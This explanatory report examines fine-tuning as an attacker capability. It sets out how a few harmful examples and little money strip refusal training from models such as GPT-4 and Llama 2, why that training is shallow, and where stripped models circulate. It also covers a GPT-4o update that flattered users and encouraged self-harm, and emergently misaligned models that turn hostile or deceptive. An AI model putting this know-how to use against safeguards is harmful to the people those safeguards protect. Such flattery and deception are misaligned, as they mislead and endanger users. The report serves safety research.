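# Fine-tuning access as an attacker capability class

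## What does the power to fine-tune give an attacker?

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a comparatively small set of new examples. Developers use it to adapt a general model to legal drafting, medical notes or a language that the original training covered poorly. An attacker can use it to remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, or to make the model better at a harmful task. Security researchers group attackers into capability classes according to what they can do to a system and with what resources. People who can fine-tune a model form one such class, which is much smaller than the class of people who can only type requests to it.

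Suppose three people want the same model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with a weapon. The prompt-only attacker has an ordinary account and can send text and read replies. The fine-tuning customer can upload training data to a provider, which trains a private version of the model on it and lets the customer use that version without handing over the model itself. The weight holder has downloaded or stolen the model and runs it on machines the developer has no connection to.

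What attackers can do to a model can change within days, even if the model itself doesn't. According to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI from CTC at West Point, the Chinese company Moonshot AI began serving its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published it for download on July 27. From then on, attackers could fine-tune their own copies.

### Weights and training

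A language model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and a comparatively simple program that uses them to predict what text comes next. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model. Developers produce the weights in stages. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, the model learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and acquires most of its knowledge, including unwanted knowledge. Later stages shape its behaviour. They include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge mostly intact.

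Fine-tuning works the same way as the developer's own later training. It adjusts the weights so that the model's outputs move towards the training examples, whether those examples teach refusal or undo it.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets an attacker fine-tune a model with less hardware because it trains far fewer numbers. Suppose one layer of the model is a square table of numbers W, with d rows and d columns. Full fine-tuning adjusts all d² numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, d columns), where r is small. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. With d at 4,000 and r at 10, LoRA trains 80,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The trained tables form a small file, called an adapter, that anyone with the original weights can add to their own copy.

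*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts both LoRA and full retraining as fine-tuning, since both update the parameters the model runs on, and excludes methods that use only prompts. The survey also covers attackers who target a model's users by poisoning someone else's training data or publishing a sabotaged adapter. The attacker considered here is the model's own user, who wants its help with something harmful.

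### The ladder of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists seven ways to share a model, from fully private to fully public with training data and code included. Four levels of access cover most of what matters to an attacker. One of them, access to output probabilities, is not on that list.

| Access | What the attacker can change | What the defender still sees and can revoke | Safeguards that remain |
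|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The input | Every request and reply; the account; the model itself | Refusal training, filters, identity checks, bans, patches |
| Prompts with output probabilities | The input, with a finer view of each change's effect | The same, and the probabilities themselves | The same |
| Fine-tuning service | The weights, but only through data the provider accepts | The training data, the modified model and all its use | Filters and account controls; refusal training only as far as it survives |
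| Open or stolen weights | The weights and all the software around them | Nothing by default; no recall | Whatever in the weights survives tampering |

When an attacker can only send prompts, the provider keeps almost all the control. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with six safeguards around an AI assistant: refusal training, identity checks on customers, classifiers that screen each request and reply, account bans backed by reports to the authorities, cash bounties for reported weaknesses, and patches every 24 hours. Only refusal training is part of the model's weights, while the other five depend on the provider running the model.

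Some interfaces return output probabilities along with the text. These are the probabilities a language model computes for every possible next word or word fragment. An attacker can use them to tell which attempts are making progress, because two refusals can read identically even when the model was nearly certain of one and close to answering in the other. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of access for outside testers for much the same reason. It lets testers estimate the model's behaviour directly instead of inferring it from repeated samples. The paper also warns that the probabilities can leak details of the model's size and architecture. The provider still sees every request, though, and can stop returning the probabilities at any time.

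An attacker using a fine-tuning service can change the model's weights, but only through the provider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model with this level of access. The provider can inspect the uploaded examples, test the modified model before anyone uses it, monitor how the customer uses it and delete it. There is some reason to doubt how well these checks work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that several published demonstrations of tampering (changing a model's weights or internal activity) used fine-tuning services, without downloading the model.

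Once an attacker has a model's weights, the provider can no longer control how the model is used. A developer can ship a filter with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, but users can choose not to run it. The developer also can't recall the model. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but existing copies keep working and a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it.

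Stealing a model's weights gives an attacker the same access as an open release, and arguably leaves the defender worse off. A developer planning an open release can at least test the model on the assumption that someone will tamper with it. The developer of a closed model may be relying on filters and bans that don't apply to a stolen copy, and closed models are more capable on average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but expressed doubt that AI data centres could hold off the best-resourced attackers.

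Hardware limits what weight holders can do. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than anyone can run at home. *Guardrails Under Test* treats this as a logistics barrier and not a safety property, because an operator with enough hardware could strip the model's safeguards and sell access to it. A single well-equipped weight holder can supply any number of people who know only how to type a prompt, which weakens the distinction between attacker classes. Stripped copies of smaller models already circulate on the same public sites as the originals.

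### Why fine-tuning needs its own rung

Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning on custom data in the same "grey-box" tier as output probabilities, between plain prompting and full access to the model's internals. The grouping is sensible for their purpose, which is to describe how much an outside tester can learn. But the two kinds of access should be separated when judging a safety claim, because output probabilities reveal more about the model the developer tested, while fine-tuning produces a different model.

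Suppose a developer tests a model and finds that it refuses nearly every harmful request. An attacker then fine-tunes the model, which changes its weights. The developer's results support a conclusion about the fine-tuned model only if there is evidence that refusals survive this kind of training. That evidence has to come from testing modified models, however often or cleverly the developer prompts the original.

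The safety argument that Clymer and colleagues built for a hosted assistant relies partly on four claims: that the safeguards tested are a conservative stand-in for those in use, that the model behaves in deployment as it did in testing, that the safeguards stay in place, and that the developer will correct the deployment within about a month of spotting rising risk. A customer with fine-tuning access puts the first three in question, but the provider can still make corrections. If an attacker holds the weights, all four claims fail. The argument covers safeguards around a hosted service, so this isn't a flaw in it.

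A pilot benchmark in *Guardrails Under Test* gives a rough idea of how far a model's test results can fail to carry over to modified versions of it. Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism, each a single question with no attempt at evasion. Overall, 57% of responses were full refusals. Two of the models were versions whose safety training someone had deliberately removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Two models is a tiny sample, but nobody would have predicted those figures from tests of the original versions alone.

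Some models already give harmful answers to attackers who can only prompt them, so fine-tuning access may add little because there is not much refusal to remove. In the same pilot, changing only the stated reason for a request, from a harmful purpose to research, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. The British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), assessed Kimi K3 in July, while Moonshot was still only hosting it, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

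An attacker who evades safeguards by prompting may have to do it again for the next request and after the next patch, whereas a successfully fine-tuned model needs no further evasion. Fine-tuning can also add skill. UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. That result measures the model as Moonshot served it, and the same model might complete more steps if someone trained it specifically for attacks.

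Attackers gain the most from fine-tuning when the prompt-level safeguards are good. As a hosted model's refusals and filters improve, its test results become a less reliable guide to what the same model would do for someone who has its weights.

### Safety cases and bounded claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces this wording to the UK Ministry of Defence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case against misuse. In an inability case, developers argue that the model lacks the skill to give dangerous help. In a control case, they accept that the model has the skill and rely on measures that keep attackers from using it. Fine-tuning threatens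 both because it can add skill and remove some of the measures.

Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment, whereas safety cases in other industries cover a system from early design to decommissioning. This criticism is stronger for open-weight models because a developer cannot decommission a model that strangers have copied, so any claim about the model's later life has to hold without the developer's help.

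A system's operating environment includes the people trying to break it. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of *any* model. If so, "this model is safe against fine-tuning" is false for every capable model. A safety claim would then be worth making only if it specified the class of attackers it covers and their attack budget, which is a limit on the examples, computing power, money, time or skill they can use.

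*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares model safeguards to safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover an expert who has an hour or a blowtorch.

The TL-15 test is narrow in scope but favors the attacker within that scope, and each of its details limits what the rating shows. UL (2009), the American body behind the rating, has testers attack only the door and front face of a TL-15 safe, while its highest class, TXTL-60X6, covers the whole body and allows torches and explosives. Two skilled testers get 15 minutes of net working time, counted only while a tool is in use, and they succeed if they open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches (American Security Safes, *A TL Rated Safe Guide*). They also study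 the drawings and engineering specifications beforehand, which few burglars could do (American Security Safes, *UL Rated Safes*).

A bounded claim about a model needs the same four parts:

- Access: which rung of the ladder the attacker stands on. For the safe, this is the door and front face, with the drawings in hand.
- Permitted methods: what the attacker may do from there. One of the defences that Qi and colleagues examined assumed an attacker who alters weights only by fine-tuning, and left out pruning, which deletes parts of the model.
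- Budget: how much the attacker can spend, in whatever units make a difference. The safe's budget is two experts and 15 minutes.
- Harm to be prevented: what counts as a successful attack. For the safe it is an open door or a hole of a given size. For a model it should be a specific kind of help, and usually help beyond what existing models and tools already provide, since that difference is the marginal risk of the release.

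Written out with invented figures, a complete claim might read:

> Suppose an attacker has the released weights, one experienced engineer, four weeks and $10,000 of computing power. They may fine-tune the weights by any method but not alter them in other ways. The resulting model cannot give them more help with producing a listed biological agent than they could get from models and tools already available.

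Each part of the claim can be wrong on its own. The engineer might be more skilled than the testers were, the price of computing might fall, or an attacker might use methods other than fine-tuning, since real attackers aren't bound by that restriction. Because the claim spells out these parts, critics can see which one to dispute and testers know what to try. They can't do either if the claim is only "tamper-resistant", with no budget given.

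Clymer and colleagues' safety case already has this form, but it covers only access to a hosted assistant. Their attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts as misuse only if it takes more than two weeks. The harm is large-scale damage, through a named pathway, above a set threshold of expected risk. Extending the claim to greater access by replacing "assistant" with "weights" would leave the budget unchanged, but most of the reasons for believing the claim would no longer apply.

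The comparison with safes fails in one respect. Opening one TL-15 safe doesn't shorten the 15 minutes needed for the next, but someone who strips a model's safeguards can publish the result, and everyone after that only has to download it. For open weights, the budget therefore has to cover the most capable attacker who might share their work, not just the typical one, or else the claim has to say that it excludes people who use someone else's modified copy.

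### Attackers and accidents

People also lose safeguards by accident. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on its customer-service records and end up with a version that is more likely to answer harmful requests. Li and colleagues found in experiments that purely benign training examples can compromise the safety behaviour of models trained to follow instructions. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, earlier test results no longer apply to the new model, whether or not anyone intended an attack.

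Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a fault that ordinary use triggers once in a million times may be one that an attacker can trigger every time. Failure rates from past use are therefore a fair guide to the risk of accidents but a poor guide to the risk of attacks. For example, a developer might run 1,000 typical customer fine-tuning jobs and find that the model keeps its refusals in 999 of them. That failure rate may be acceptable for accidents, but the security claim fails if an attacker could find and repeat the remaining job within the stated budget.

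The remedies also differ. The customer-service company wants its model to stay safe, so the developer can expect some cooperation if it asks the company to repeat the safety tests after training or supplies extra examples of refusal to mix in. A weight holder bent on misuse will ignore this advice. Safeguards against accidents are still worth having. Qi, Wei and colleagues count resistance to benign modification as progress, provided developers are clear that this is what they have shown.

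People who test a model's limits out of curiosity or for amusement fall between these two groups. They intend no serious harm, but they deliberately push on the safeguards, so averages for ordinary customers don't describe them. They fit best in a bounded claim as attackers with a very small budget.

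## How little fine-tuning undoes safety training, and why?

In October and November 2023, four research groups reported that a small amount of fine-tuning could remove most of a chat model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) attacked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's fine-tuning service and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model, through its weights. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the weights of eight models from five organisations. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) attacked the largest model in the Llama 2 family. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's service to attack GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, and found that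 it was no more resistant.

| Study | Model and access | Training examples | Cost | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi, Zeng and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning service | 10 | Under $0.20 | Harmful answers: 1.8% to 88.8% |
| Qi, Zeng and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat, weights | 10 | Five training steps | Harmful answers: 0.3% to 50.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight open-weight models, weights | 100 | One hour on one graphics processor | Violations: 0–25.5% to 98–99.5% |
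| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B, weights | Withheld | Under $200 | Refusals: 95% to 0.6% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4, fine-tuning service | 340 | Under $245 (estimate) | Harmful answers: 6.8% to 94.9% |

The percentages don't all measure the same thing. Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave each model 330 harmful instructions and counted an answer only if GPT-4 gave it the worst score on a five-point scale. Zhan and colleagues graded answers to 59 prompts by hand and also counted answers that helped while advising against the act. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, so a useless answer could count as compliance. The table therefore can't show which model lost the most of its safety training. But the differences before and after fine-tuning are so large that another measure would probably still show a difference.

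After the first 50 examples, adding more made little difference. Yang and colleagues raised the violation rate of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 from zero to 93% with 50 examples, 99.5% with 100 and 100% with 500. By their count, Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make that model safe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found a similar plateau with the smaller Llama, which gave harmful answers 80.3% of the time after 50 examples and 80.0% after 100. A safety claim that held only against attackers with fewer than 50 examples would cover very few attackers.

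Preparing data made up most of the cost of undoing GPT-4's safety training. Zhan and colleagues estimated that it cost about $180 and the fine-tuning itself about $63. The fine-tuning figure is a guess scaled up from the price for GPT-3.5, because OpenAI had no public price for fine-tuning GPT-4.

The modified models were about as capable as the originals. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Llama 2 70B went from 0.62 to 0.63 and GPT-4 from 0.820 to 0.813. This makes fine-tuning more attractive than a crude attack that damages the model along with its safeguards. Fine-tuning also reduced refusals more than prompting did. Under a simple prompt-based attack, the original Llama 2 chat models still refused between 35% and 55% of requests. Lermen and colleagues tried the same prompts on the fine-tuned 7B and 70B versions, which refused none.

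The effect also spread beyond the training examples. Yang and colleagues trained models only on English examples with a single question and answer, then tested them on three kinds of harm left out of the training data. Their modified Llama broke the rules on 98.5% of the test questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, and modified models usually stayed compliant through several turns of conversation. In GPT-4, the effect did not extend to every request. When Zhan and colleagues wrote 16 harder requests, the fine-tuned model answered 10 outright but refused the other 6 until they persuaded it further in conversation. Such persuasion had no effect on the original GPT-4. An attacker with fine-tuning access can also use prompts, and the two methods work better together.

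### Has the required amount risen?

All of those models are now several generations old. In the year after these results, the main change was that attacks got cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes on one rented processor, for less than $2.50. The resulting adapter is less than 100 megabytes. The paper estimates that such attacks took hundreds of hours of computing time in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

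There is little sign since then that safety training has become harder to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) were able to remove the safeguards from all 21 open-weight models they tested with little loss of ability, although they were looking for the most damaging attack, not the smallest one that works. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), the start-up Abliteration released a version of GLM-5.3 without its built-in refusals around the start of September 2026, when the Chinese developer Z.ai had published the original just the month before. The start-up edited the weights directly instead of training on harmful examples, and says that the model kept its reasoning and programming ability.

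The only hint that models have become more resistant comes from the tests in Li and colleagues' survey, where some weight-editing attacks that worked on earlier models had less effect on modern open ones. Success didn't rise or fall steadily with model size. But weight editing differs from training on harmful examples, so these results don't show that ten examples are no longer enough.

The number of examples an attacker needs has probably not risen much since 2023. This is an inference from how easily fine-tuning removes current models' safety training, and repeating the 2023 experiments on a current model, with 10, 50 and 100 examples, would give better evidence. But Kimi K3 is forty times the size of Llama 2 70B, so hardware is now likely to be the main expense in fine-tuning the largest open models.

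### Harmless training data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues also trained their two models on ordinary data that nobody had designed to cause harm, such as general instructions with helpful answers. A single pass over one such dataset raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%, and a pass over another raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. The same two datasets took Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. Teaching the Llama model to answer questions about images took it from zero to 18.8%. (The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

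This effect is much smaller than the one harmful examples produce, but it happens to people who aren't trying to weaken a model's safety training. It also varies by topic. Refusals to help with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were weaker than others in every case, so a company that spot-checks its model on one or two other topics could miss the damage. Mixing refusals into the training data helped only partly. Adding 250 safety examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 added, the rate was 22.1%, about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

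Some models hardly erode at all. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on the same three harmless tasks:

| Harmless task | Harmful answers, Llama (1.5% before) | Harmful answers, Gemma (1.8% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising dialogues | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
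| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |

The two models are similar in size and age, and both refused almost everything before fine-tuning, so their initial refusal rates did not predict that one's would fall far more than the other's. A developer who wants to promise customers that ordinary fine-tuning is safe has to measure its effect on each model, and preferably for each kind of task. Li and colleagues still found the problem in newer models in 2026.

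### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the training data. In the best-known case, reported in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code, and the resulting model gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions about other subjects. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where narrow training on one kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general.

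An OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), repeated the experiment and extended it from code to advice. For each subject, the researchers generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Training on wrong advice caused more misalignment than training on insecure code, though the researchers put this down to how they had generated the data. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to catch by reading through the training data, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

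Later work found the effect in several model families. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts results on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including one where a single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough. For a layer of width 4,000, such an adapter has 8,000 trainable parameters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts which answers will go wrong afterwards. They also looked for a training schedule that taught the narrow task equally well with less general damage, but found no strong example.

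Emergent misalignment differs from losing refusals. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* notes that a model can become hostile or deceptive in open conversation and still decline direct harmful requests. A fine-tuned model can therefore pass a refusal test and still be badly misaligned. The model's ordinary users are the most exposed to this misalignment. It isn't obviously useful to an attacker who wants competent help, because a model that has learned to give bad advice may give the attacker bad advice too.

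### Refusal in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that 10 or 100 examples can outweigh 100,000 because safety training acts mainly on the opening of an answer. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In tests on harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time, and Gemma opened with a single phrase 96.7% of the time. If a model gets past that opening, little in its training leads it back to a refusal.

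One experiment tested base models, which have been pretrained but not safety-trained. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began each answer with a short apology and the start of a refusal. For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had already learned in pretraining that text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin.

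To see whether real chat models take this shortcut, the researchers compared each one with its base model, token by token, along the same harmful answers. At each position, let p(v) be the probability that the chat model gives to token v coming next, and q(v) the probability that the base model gives it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

D = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

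The sum runs over every possible next token, and D is zero when the models give every token the same probability. D was large for the first few tokens and much smaller for later ones, so safety training had mostly changed the start of the response.

Safety training can look effective in tests even if it changes only the probability of a harmful answer's first token. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 0.5 and 0.8 in the base model, so their product is 0.4. If safety training cuts the first to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the product drops to 0.0008. The model now almost never gives the answer, but an attacker has to restore only the first token's probability to get it back.

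Fine-tuning is well suited to restoring the probability of a compliant opening. A chat model gives such an opening almost no probability, and each training step changes the weights most where the model's predictions are furthest from the training example. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the early tokens produced by far the largest adjustments. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

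The shortcut probably comes from how developers make safety data. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse partway through. In reinforcement learning, where a model's own answers earn rewards or penalties, the model soon learns to open with a refusal and then rarely produces a harmful continuation for the training to penalise.

In one of two interventions to test the explanation, Qi, Panda and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of answers that start out harmful and then switch to a refusal. Forcing the first five tokens of a harmful answer then produced harmful output 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the new model's safety less than the original's. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke its safety, though in several cases the attack succeeded less often than on the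 original model.

The other intervention modified the fine-tuning procedure to strongly discourage changes to the first five tokens. After training on harmful examples, Llama gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under normal training. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. This is strong evidence that the opening tokens matter. Only a provider that runs the training itself can use this defence, because an attacker who has the weights would use the normal procedure.

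### A wrapper over intact abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) offer a related explanation in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They propose that fine-tuning rarely removes an ability the model acquired in pretraining. Instead it adds a "wrapper", a small transformation that changes what the model does with the ability. If pretraining gave the model a function f, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper.

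The researchers worked mainly with small artificial models because they could know exactly which abilities those models had. In one set-up, they take a model that can count the a's in a string and fine-tune it to count the b's. They choose training strings that all have, say, two more b's than a's, so the model can get every answer right by counting the a's and adding two. Models tend to learn such a shortcut when it is simple enough. Given a string with three a's and nine b's, a model that has learned this shortcut answers five instead of nine. Someone who saw only its training results would think it had learned to count b's.

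Several findings suggested that the old ability was still present. The researchers could often restore it by deleting a few weights or neurons. They could also recover the answers expected of the original model with a linear probe, a simple formula for extracting information from a model's internal activity. The ability returned within a few steps when they fine-tuned the model again on some of its pretraining data. Similar results on a language model trained on simple children's stories gave some support for this conclusion in a more realistic setting.

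Counting letters is very different from refusing to help with weapons, so the toy results need support from full-sized chat models, and the 2023 attacks provide some. A hundred English examples couldn't have taught a model much about three kinds of harm they didn't mention, or how to discuss them in Chinese. More likely, the model already had this knowledge and the examples changed whether it used it. The unchanged exam scores also fit this explanation.

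Research on the internal activity of chat models also supports this. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmfulness remain readable well into a harmful answer, and grow clearer as it continues, if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and take the reading there. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that after harmless fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, a linear probe can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. So the part of the model that registers harm seems to survive while its connection to refusing weakens.

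### Drift back towards pretraining

Pretraining uses far more text than safety training does. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that, because of this difference, a model disturbed by further fine-tuning tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity.

Their theory treats a language model as a device for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, so the compression rate shows how closely a model fits a given dataset. They then ask what happens to the fit on two datasets, one large and one small, when a little new data comes in. In simplified form, the result is

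N₁ · Δ₁ ≈ N₂ · Δ₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the pretraining and safety datasets, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are how far the model's behaviour moves away from each. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large, the same disturbance moves the model roughly 10,000 times as far from its safety training as from its pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the stiff spring hardly stretches and the weak one gives.

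The relation holds only up to a constant factor and depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which the researchers list as the theory's main limitation. The experiments matter more. In one, the researchers saved copies of a model at successive points in its fine-tuning, then compared training it forwards, towards a later copy, with training it backwards, towards an earlier one. Training backwards was easier in every comparison, though often only slightly. For Llama 2 7B on safety data, one pair of training losses was 0.273 backwards and 0.281 forwards.

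Ji and colleagues trained small models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Safety fell steeply at first and then levelled off, as one would expect if the model were returning to an earlier state. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower after the unsafe training. Safety also fell more steeply in models with more pretraining and in larger models, in a comparison of Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters.

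There is reason to doubt that this trend extends to the largest current models, though they would be the easiest to strip of safety training if it did. The experiment stopped at 7 billion parameters, and in 2026 Li and colleagues found no steady relation between model size and attack success. Yang and colleagues found that models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were almost equally vulnerable.

### Would more safety training help?

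The three explanations are compatible. Safety training could act mainly on the opening words of a response, leave the underlying abilities intact, and be easy to reverse because it used so little data. But the explanations lead to different predictions about what a developer would gain from more safety training.

If safety training is easily undone because refusal depends on the opening words, more training of the usual kind should do little, since it would mostly reinforce the same opening. Training that reaches further into the answer should help. The 256 examples of broken-off answers helped against forced openings and accidental erosion, and to a lesser extent against harmful fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) has since produced a larger effect of this kind, with a method that suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall as a standard one,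 including deep into the answer. The resulting models were better at resisting forced openings. This helps against people who can only prompt or control the start of an answer, but it doesn't establish whether an attacker would need more than a few extra steps of fine-tuning to undo the safety training.

The wrapper explanation is more pessimistic because it implies that the ability stays in the model however much safety training a developer adds, and that an attacker can uncover it again. A better wrapper might take longer to remove, but a few fine-tuning steps were enough in the experiments of Jain and colleagues. On this view, the only lasting remedy is a model that lacks the ability.

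Elasticity suggests that safety training would hold much better if its dataset approached the size of the pretraining dataset, which no developer is likely to attempt. Over the range that Ji and colleagues tested, however, more safe examples made safety collapse faster. They suggest cleaning the pretraining data instead, so that the model returns to a less harmful state, but they add that this is expensive.

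The eight models in *Shadow Alignment* provide a rough check. The safety datasets whose size Yang and colleagues knew ranged from 70,000 to 200,000 examples, and every model ended up with a violation rate of at least 98%. The larger datasets brought no visible benefit. This is weak evidence, because the models differed in many other ways and 100 fine-tuning examples pushed all of them close to the maximum. A test with five or ten examples might have revealed differences between them.

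The explanation based on opening words has the best support of the three, because Qi, Panda and colleagues changed the supposed cause in real chat models and saw the effect change. The wrapper account rests on cleaner but much simpler models, and the elasticity account on small models and a stylised theory. None of the three explains emergent misalignment very well. A model that still refuses direct requests hasn't lost its refusing openings, and a return to pretraining doesn't explain why insecure code in particular would bring out hostility. Zhang and colleagues found that the pattern is partly predictable beforehand, which suggests that narrow training amplifies tendencies already in the model. That loosely fits the wrapper account.

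### Modified models in circulation

Many people no longer need to run these attacks themselves. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", labels that mark them as having had their safeguards removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, on the news site Transformer). Hugging Face took down one model that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks, but many of the others were still there in November.

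The figure is a count of labels, so it is only a rough guide to how many stripped models exist. Several entries may be copies of the same model in different file formats, and some will be small or old models that could give little help with anything dangerous. The tags also cover models whose makers edited the weights directly, without fine-tuning. But the count misses untagged stripped models and those that people keep on their own machines or share elsewhere.

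Models stripped of their original safeguards are also for sale. The company Abliteration markets its version of GLM-5.3 to developers who want help with offensive security work and find mainstream models too cautious. Its models still refuse to write sexual content involving children or text about self-harm, so the company has replaced Z.ai's limits with its own. 商傳媒 reports that the voluntary safety checks the US government introduced in August 2026 don't cover open-source models, and that no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

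## What can a provider promise when customers fine-tune but never hold the weights?

Nobody can recall the models circulating on Hugging Face whose refusals have been stripped out. A provider that fine-tunes models for its customers and runs them on its own machines is better placed, because an attacker has to go through steps that the provider controls. It needs that control, since ten harmful examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service in 2023.

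The checks also have to work at scale. OpenAI opened its service in August 2023 and reported the following year that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it. Staff can't read that many training files, so software has to make most of the decisions.

### One job from upload to use

Suppose two customers use the same service. One wants a model that sorts complaints, and the other wants a model that no longer refuses. Each opens an account, uploads a file of examples and starts a training job.

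The provider can ask for proof of identity when a customer opens an account. This makes it harder for a banned attacker to come back under another name, though it won't reveal what the customer intends. Permissions inside an account offer less protection against attackers. *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide to Microsoft's Foundry platform, describes a setup in which ordinary users may train a model but only owners may deploy it. That protects a company from its own staff, but it doesn't stop an attacker who opened the account, because that attacker is the owner.

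Microsoft also screens training files automatically on import. If the screen finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, Microsoft doesn't charge for it, and the customer gets a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm. The message helps honest customers clean up their files, but it also shows dishonest ones which categories the screen detected, so a provider would do well to count failed jobs per customer.

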